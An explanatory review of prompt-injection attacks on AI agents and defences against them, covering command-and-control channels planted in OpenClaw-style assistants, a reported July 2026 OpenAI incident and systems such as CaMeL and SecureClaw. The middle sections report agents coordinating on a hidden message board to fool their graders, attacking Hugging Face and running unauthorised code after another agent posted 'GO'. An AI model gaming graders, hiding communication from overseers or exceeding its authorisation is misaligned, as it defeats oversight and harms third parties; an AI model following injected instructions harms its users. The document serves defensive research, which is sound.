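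The number of stages in an attack doesn't show how harmful it is. The attack that installed malware through Devin had three stages, fewer than average, but gave the attacker control of a machine.

Persistence appears in 17 of the 36 entries, but command and control through prompts appears in only two, ZombAI and Reprompt. No attack includes more than five stages. Command and control may be rare because attackers seldom need it. An attacker who wants a company's customer records can ask for them in the first injection, and keeping a channel open gives defenders more time to find it.

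### Demonstrations on OpenClaw and similar assistants

The review ends in January 2026, just as a new kind of assistant was making both conditions much easier to meet. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs continuously on its user's computer and can manage a calendar, browse the web and run commands. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025, and it soon had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest.

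*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer. A user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contained injected instructions. The agent then began checking the researchers' server for new tasks, either every 30 minutes or when the user greeted it. For one of those tasks, it sent the researchers the keys and tokens it used to access the user's other services.

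Several of OpenClaw's default settings made this possible. The agent could run commands without asking the user and outside OpenClaw's optional isolated environment. It kept the user's keys in plain text. It built its system prompt partly from files it could edit, including a list of tasks to carry out every half hour. McCauley and colleagues compare this to breaking an old rule of secure computing, that a program shouldn't be able to rewrite its own instructions while running.

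A day later, Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, reported a demonstration by another security company, Zenity. In it, an employee connects OpenClaw to their employer's chat and document services, and an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. OpenClaw then accepts instructions from a new chat account that belongs to the attacker. The attacker could use this account to read, send out or delete files. Zenity also showed that the attacker's influence could survive a restart and the removal of the chat account. The attack was possible only because OpenClaw could change its own settings without approval and because it read outside text in the same context as the user's requests.

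In Zenity's scenario, unlike in the usual case, only the first instruction is an injection. The model's one mistake is to follow it and add the attacker's account. After that, the application presents the attacker's messages as coming from an authorised person, so a model that obeys them is ranking its sources correctly. Better training would help the model resist the injection but not the later messages.

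Rehberger's *Agent Commander* (Embrace The Red) covered the assistants OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw. The injected text reached them through an email, a document and a website. All three then checked in regularly with Rehberger's server and accepted tasks in plain English. One task had OpenClaw open an email inbox, take a screenshot and upload it.

These assistants could run recurring tasks without their users' involvement and could change those tasks. OpenClaw also lets an agent finish a routine check without messaging the user. Most users would want this, since they don't need a message every half hour when nothing has happened, but it hid the contact with the server "surprisingly well".

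The channel was less reliable than conventional malware. Some agents followed only part of their instructions, and one eventually stopped following them. Another noticed the planted instructions while summarising its notes for the day. Embrace The Red gives no success rates, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often such a channel would last.

The demonstrations also differ on how much the model matters. According to Underhill, switching models wouldn't materially change the outcome of Zenity's attack. Rehberger found that Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attacks than other models, although testing eventually revealed reliable ways past it. The attack on NanoClaw was very easy because the software used a much older model by default. The most likely explanation is that the model affects how hard it is for an attacker to get in, while the assistant's design determines what the attacker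 can do afterwards.

None of the three accounts includes a reply from the developers to the demonstration. McCauley and colleagues note that OpenClaw warns users during setup that it is insecure but leaves several unsafe settings on. Its developers have fixed ordinary bugs quickly. When a security company reported one that let a malicious web page run commands on a user's computer, they soon patched it. The control channels were harder to patch because they relied mostly on features that worked as intended.

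### No confirmed criminal use

Security researchers developed ZombAI, Reprompt and the three demonstrations on OpenClaw and similar assistants. Neither their accounts nor Brodt and colleagues' review confirms that criminals have controlled an agent through a continuing channel of prompts. Underhill reported on 4 February 2026 that there was no sign of anyone using Zenity's technique in real attacks.

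Criminals had already attacked OpenClaw's users in a simpler way. McCauley and colleagues report that someone published malicious add-ons, known as skills, in a public library for OpenClaw agents. The skills contained instructions for agents to download and run Atomic Stealer, a conventional program that steals passwords and personal information from Apple computers. The attackers needed the agent only to install the program, so they did not have to keep sending it instructions.

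The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that none have occurred. A company that found its agent visiting GitHub every half hour might reasonably assume the visits were part of the agent's job. To discover the attack, someone would have to read the agent's saved notes and the text it had fetched, and few companies keep records of either.

### Control without a shared goal

A compromised agent exchanges messages with the attacker's server, and its actions depend on what it receives. People sometimes call this coordination, which is accurate in that narrow sense. But coordination usually means that several parties adjust their actions to each other in pursuit of a shared goal, and nothing in these demonstrations shows that the agents wanted what the attacker wanted.

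An agent that follows planted instructions isn't necessarily coordinating with the attacker, because it might not distinguish the attacker from the user. If a task appears in its own list of routine checks, the agent has good reason to attribute it to the user. Rehberger suggests that repetition makes this worse, because the planted steps seem more normal each time the agent carries them out.

Still, the agent contributes more than ordinary malware, whose controller has to specify each command. Rehberger could state an aim and leave the agent to work out the steps. "Control" describes the relationship better than "coordination", as long as it doesn't suggest that the attacker directs every move or that the agent always obeys.

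Many compromised agents could work for the same attacker without coordinating with each other. If a thousand assistants each checked the same server, the attacker could divide work among them even if none had any information about the others.

### The agents that used a message board

In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents actually coordinated with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

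OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which some tasks were impossible. One agent concluded that its task couldn't be solved and posted a request for help, which started the main board. Other agents replied, and they were soon working together on ways to fool the software they believed would grade their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

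These agents shared an aim. They assigned each other jobs, asked each other to wait, and vetoed plans. Some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks in order to run experiments for the group. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another vetoed it as social engineering. The agents also got in each other's way, but they were clearly trying to coordinate.

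| | Agents under an attacker's control | Agents on the message board |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the contact | An outsider, through injected text | The agents themselves |
| Who chose the aim | The attacker | The agents, in trying to pass their test |
| Where the messages were | On a server or website the attacker could edit | Mostly in OpenAI's own package store |
| Whether the agents knew about each other | Not necessarily | Yes, and they were excited to find each other |

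METR traces the agents' original instructions to ExploitGym and their later ones to other agents. It doesn't describe any outsider planting instructions, so this was not a prompt injection attack in the usual sense.

However, some of the messages worked much like injected text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had approved the action, so the agent had followed text from a source with no authority to give the order.

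OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists messages of this kind as one of three main factors, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence over long periods. The company believes the habit of communicating came from training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool. It now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

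The agents' own aims probably explain why they joined the attack better than the messages do. METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted access to the marking software or information about it, while only 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. But the figures suggest that most agents saw a benefit for themselves or the group and weren't simply obeying orders.

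The agents also had trouble telling who had written a message. Anyone with access to the board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents responded by signing their messages digitally, which let readers check that two messages came from the same author. At least 19 agents posted the keys needed for this, and they sent 429 signed messages.

This check could establish which agent had written a message without relying on a model's judgement of style, but it couldn't establish whether that agent had any right to give instructions. At least one agent also seems to have accepted a signature without verifying it.

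An attacker could combine the two kinds of contact by posting injected instructions where many agents already talk to each other. McCauley and colleagues raise this possibility for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 1.5 million registered accounts in early February 2026. They argue that one effective post in a popular forum could reach a huge number of agents with internet access. They didn't test this, and Moltbook couldn't verify that its members were agents, so an attacker may have been able to reach far fewer than 1.5 million agents.

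## Whether restricting the agent's powers prevents the harm

An attacker can't keep sending new instructions to an agent that has no way to fetch them, even if its model easily mistakes data for instructions. If restrictions like this prevented every kind of failure, developers could build a safe system around a model that attackers can still fool.

David C recommends safeguards that constrain what the system can do and don't depend on a language model. He passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Developers wouldn't give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so they shouldn't give it to a model reading that outsider's emails.

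Applied strictly, the rule would stop the budgeting assistant from adding up the user's spending for March. Anyone who sends the user a penny can write a payment reference. Once the assistant reads a stranger's reference, the rule takes away its power to make transfers, which seems sensible, but also its access to the user's other transactions, because the stranger has no right to see them. A useful agent therefore needs one part that reads strangers' text and another that keeps the user's powers.

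### An email sent through CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, divides the agent between two models. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their manager, Priya, and types her address. The privileged model sees only this request and the tools' descriptions. It writes a short program like this one, which follows an example in Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues' *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025):

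```
events = calendar.read("today")
summary = quarantined_model("Write these as a short list", events)
email.send("priya@example.com", summary)
```

Before any model reads the calendar, the program already specifies which tools will run. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It stores the calendar entries as `events` without showing them to the privileged model. The quarantined model turns the entries into a list, which the interpreter stores as `summary`.

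The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but they are attached to the data, whereas Hardy's capabilities granted access to a file. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a common rule for combining labels: only people who may read every source may read the result.

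Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for the email tool. The user supplied the address, so the address passes. A strict policy might also require that Priya be allowed to read everything in the list. Under that policy, if the calendar includes a dental appointment that only the user may see, the interpreter would block the email even though the user asked for it. Kolluri and colleagues describe a looser policy that would allow the email because the decision to send it came from trusted text.

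Suppose a meeting invitation contains a hidden instruction to send the schedule to a stranger. The program has no step for a second email, and the privileged model never reads the invitation. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can only return text, so the stranger receives nothing. The injected text could still change the list, so Priya might get the wrong time for a meeting.

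### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded on AgentDojo in the 2026 conference version of the CaMeL paper. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker controlled. CaMeL's designers consider this case outside the scope of their defence. The other was arguably a scoring error, because AgentDojo's automatic check counted the agent's word-for-word quotation of hotel reviews as a successful attack.

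Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL themselves on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI.

| System | Harmless runs completed, out of 48 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 with GPT-5.2, 34 with MiMo-v2.5 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 with each model | 0 of 588 |
| RANDORI | 36 with GPT-5.2 and with Qwen3.7-plus, 31 with MiMo-v2.5 | 2 of 1,296 |

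The policy checks cut the number of completed tasks almost in half and stopped only a few more attacks, because the fixed plan had already blocked most of them. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in the plan, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. These results probably understate the value of the checks, because a determined attacker would concentrate on the other 47 pairings.

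Fixing the plan also reduces task completion. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for handling the output in advance, which stronger models seem to do better.

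### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's protection depends on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it labels data wrongly. Suppose a program starts by marking a customer as "rich" and has a line that changes this to "not rich" if their balance is low. When the balance is high, that line doesn't run, and CaMeL leaves the mark without a "secret" label, although anyone who sees it learns that the balance is high. CaMeL also treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

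Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different weakness, which appears when one agent running CaMeL passes a request to another that also runs it. In their test, a user asked an orchestrator, an agent that delegates work to others, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator got the data from a database agent and put the summary in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached a privileged model, which added an email sending the applicants' details to an outsider.

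The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query in that one agent sends another its instruction and its data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points.

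Those averages come mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger, adaptive attacks.

### Later systems that complete more tasks

RANDORI completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Garby and colleagues built it in their own small programming language and used a proof checker to verify that the language's labels don't leak in the ways the team found in CaMeL. RANDORI first tests its plan on made-up data, so it can fix errors before it reads any real outside text. The plan can also exempt specific untrusted data from the checks, but only in advance.

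These exemptions explain both successful attacks on RANDORI. The user had asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without exemptions the attack failed, but RANDORI also completed fewer harmless tasks: 30 instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons between protected and unprotected agents make protected agents look worse than they are. Researchers usually give the protected agent no human help, but let the unprotected agent take any action without approval. In practice, companies often require a person to approve an unprotected agent's important actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how many approvals each agent needs.

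The agent PRUDENTIA extends an earlier system called FIDES. FIDES lets the planning model read untrusted text if it has to, but then restricts what the agent can do, much like the falling-privilege rule. PRUDENTIA tells the model about these restrictions so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. For example, if an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals overall.

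The approval counts come from harmless tasks and assume that the user approves. They don't measure how often a user would notice that one of the ten jobs came from an attacker. A mistaken approval would also matter more, because it would cover all ten jobs.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps private data away from the model. When the agent reads an invoice, trusted software stores it and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. If the model proposes emailing the invoice, a policy engine approves that exact request, and separate software checks the approval before fetching and sending the invoice. Changing the recipient afterwards invalidates the approval.

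With GPT-4o mini, Ma and Schmid's policies reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 0.64%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%. On AgentLeak, a test of whether private data escapes, the leak rate fell from 93.95% to 3.23%. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action the policies allow is what the user wanted.

### Patterns for narrower agents

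Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models. They recommend building agents that can't do everything, on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
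| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the inputs to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
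| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text for the model that plans | Change the text that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence any step that comes before the removal |

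In an example of map-reduce, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A model reads each file separately and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself sent to accounts, but it can't make the agent send anything else.

A plan also protects the user only if its tools are narrow enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to a plan of searching for files and moving them. An injected instruction could still make the assistant find private files and put them on a public drive.

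### Limits on outgoing connections

For agents that run code, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend an isolated environment that allows only necessary connections. If a budgeting assistant could connect only to the bank and its model's provider, it couldn't send transactions to an attacker's server or fetch new instructions from one.

A list of permitted destinations limits where data goes, but not what the agent sends there. The ZombAI demonstration used GitHub, which many companies would allow. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio scenario, the invoices went to a server the company had approved. The list would also have to cover images and links in the agent's answers. It can't control what a tool's provider does with data that reaches the provider's own machines.

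SecureClaw's limits are tighter because they apply to each piece of data. Each invoice's reference number comes with a list of places where the software may send that invoice. If someone had set the limits correctly, a supplier-checking service could receive bank details but not thirty unpaid invoices.

Blocked connections are also useful evidence. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a company that investigates failed calls might catch the attack early.

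### Protecting tool descriptions

CaMeL's privileged model reads tool descriptions and treats them as trusted, so a poisoned description could affect the plan itself. This makes protecting descriptions more important.

The simplest protection is to lock the approved version of a tool's description so that the client rejects unapproved changes, but this doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start.

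TRUSTDESC, which Ye and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the provider's description of a tool with one based on the tool's code. It finds the code that the tool uses, removes comments and has a model describe what is left. It then runs the tool to check the description. In one case, the model wrote that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. Running the tool produced an error, so TRUSTDESC corrected the description.

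An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks involving 52 tools with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones, so the replacement didn't make the tools harder to use. Generating each description with Gemini 3 Flash took about 26 seconds and cost just over a cent. Ye and colleagues also tried TRUSTDESC on seven known poisoned tools, and none of the new descriptions contained the malicious or misleading text.

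Seven is a small number, and an attacker can still influence the description through the code. Ye and colleagues had an automated attacker rename functions and variables to make one of two identical tools sound better. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The attacker gained an advantage in some rounds, but it didn't grow steadily.

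*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) keeps each tool's original description but checks it against the tool's code. One prompt asks a model to summarise the code, and another asks whether the description contains anything the summary doesn't support. On 503 tools, 377 of them poisoned, the best model was right 93.8% of the time. It missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. The weakest model was right only 23.1% of the time.

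False alarms would be a bigger problem in real use, where poisoned tools are probably much rarer. If five tools in 1,000 were poisoned, the check would find about five and also flag about 126 harmless ones. One detector that read only the tools' descriptions did much worse, flagging 91.3% of harmless tools.

Both methods need the tool's source code, which a user often can't get when the server is remote. Ye and colleagues started with 20 servers and dropped eight because they were remote or required a paid account. Song and colleagues also assume that the code is harmless, and they leave the automatic rechecking of changed tools to future work. The postmark-mcp package might well have passed their check, because its code did everything in its description. Pinning tools to approved versions would help by showing the client when to run the check again.

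### What the July 2026 protocol revision changed

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol was mainly about running servers at large scale. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28*, an article written for the Agentic AI Foundation a week before the release, that a client previously had to open a session with one copy of a server and stay connected to it. Requests are now self-contained, so any copy can answer them.

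The deprecation of sampling is the change that matters most for prompt injection. The project's proposal cites complexity and low adoption as reasons. Jaiswal adds a security reason, which is that it was harder to work out who was trusting whom when servers called back into the client's model. Jaiswal advises that servers call a model provider directly instead. A malicious server would then have to pay for its own model, but it could still put injected instructions in its tool results.

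Sampling is already unavailable on some connections, despite the twelve-month grace period. According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python software kit, a server's sampling request fails on a connection under the new revision because there is no channel to carry it. Servers can still use sampling on connections under older revisions.

SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reports that the security company Akamai expected the revised specification to end session hijacking, prevent unsolicited prompts from servers and strengthen authentication. But Akamai also warned that the revision would leave more security decisions to developers and the companies running servers. For example, if a server tracked its work with predictable identifiers, an attacker might guess one and take over somebody else's task.

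Clients must still protect the model from tool descriptions. They decide whether to save the approved text, show all of it to the user and ask before a call. According to Model Context Protocol's release post, they must also subscribe to each type of change notification, so a client is not notified of changes to the tool list unless it subscribes to them.

### Tasks that need the missing powers

Critics can object that these restrictions rule out the very tasks people want agents for. Someone who asks an agent to deal with whatever is in their inbox, for example, wants strangers' emails to influence what it does.

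*AgentDyn* (2026) offers some support for this objection. It tested five defences on changing, open-ended tasks and compared the results with those on AgentDojo. Under attack, GPT-4o without a defence completed about half the tasks in both benchmarks. With most defences, it still completed more than half on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, every defence that used GPT-4o made it much less useful. Attacks there rarely succeeded, mainly because the defences blocked so much.

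Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, a system that checks an agent's programs before they run. It completed 15 of 21 AgentDojo tasks involving Slack with its policies off and 8 with them on. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks involved moving data in ways no secure policy would allow. If they are right, better engineering can't recover all the lost tasks.

However, many everyday tasks are not like this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should let untrusted data decide which actions it takes. For instance, telling regular collaborators about a holiday requires finding their addresses and then emailing them, and a program can specify both steps in advance. The objection is strongest for requests such as "do what this document says", where the user lets whoever wrote the document decide what the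 agent does. In those cases the user can read the document first, though this takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### What remains of each failure

| Failure | What can block it | What only limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | Removing the tool, or fixing the plan before the model reads outside text | Approval prompts and checks on tool descriptions | Harmful inputs to a permitted call, and actions the user let a document decide |
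| False report | For omitted actions, a list of calls that ordinary software shows the user | A fixed plan, which leaves fewer injected actions to hide | False content in an otherwise permitted answer |
| Covert contact | Closing every route to servers and pages that outsiders control | Lists of permitted destinations | Data sent to an approved destination, and copying by a tool's own server |

The entries for blocking assume that developers have built the restriction correctly. Fixing the plan in advance also doesn't help if an attacker has poisoned a description that the planning model reads, or if the plan tells the agent to obey a document. In one of Garby and colleagues' runs of CaMeL without policies, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program that could carry out any instruction it found in the file, which undid the separation between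 planning and reading.

Even a sensible plan can go wrong when it depends on what the agent sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that work through a computer's screen. The privileged model had to plan for different things the agent might find on screen, and misleading images could steer the agent from one permitted step to another. Fake cookie notices worked even when other models double-checked the screen.

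False content is the hardest to prevent, because an agent that summarises hotel reviews has to read them and write to its user. If a hotel's owner has planted a false review, the summary may be wrong even though the agent made no unauthorised call and contacted nobody. Garby and colleagues note that four separate research teams were left with much the same cases, in which the attack was in the meaning of the text.

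Some answers don't require a model to read the outside text. The budgeting assistant's plan could have ordinary code add up the amounts for March and put the total straight into the answer, and then nothing in a payment reference could change it. But if the user asked how much of the money went on presents, a model would have to read the references, and the people who wrote them could influence the answer.
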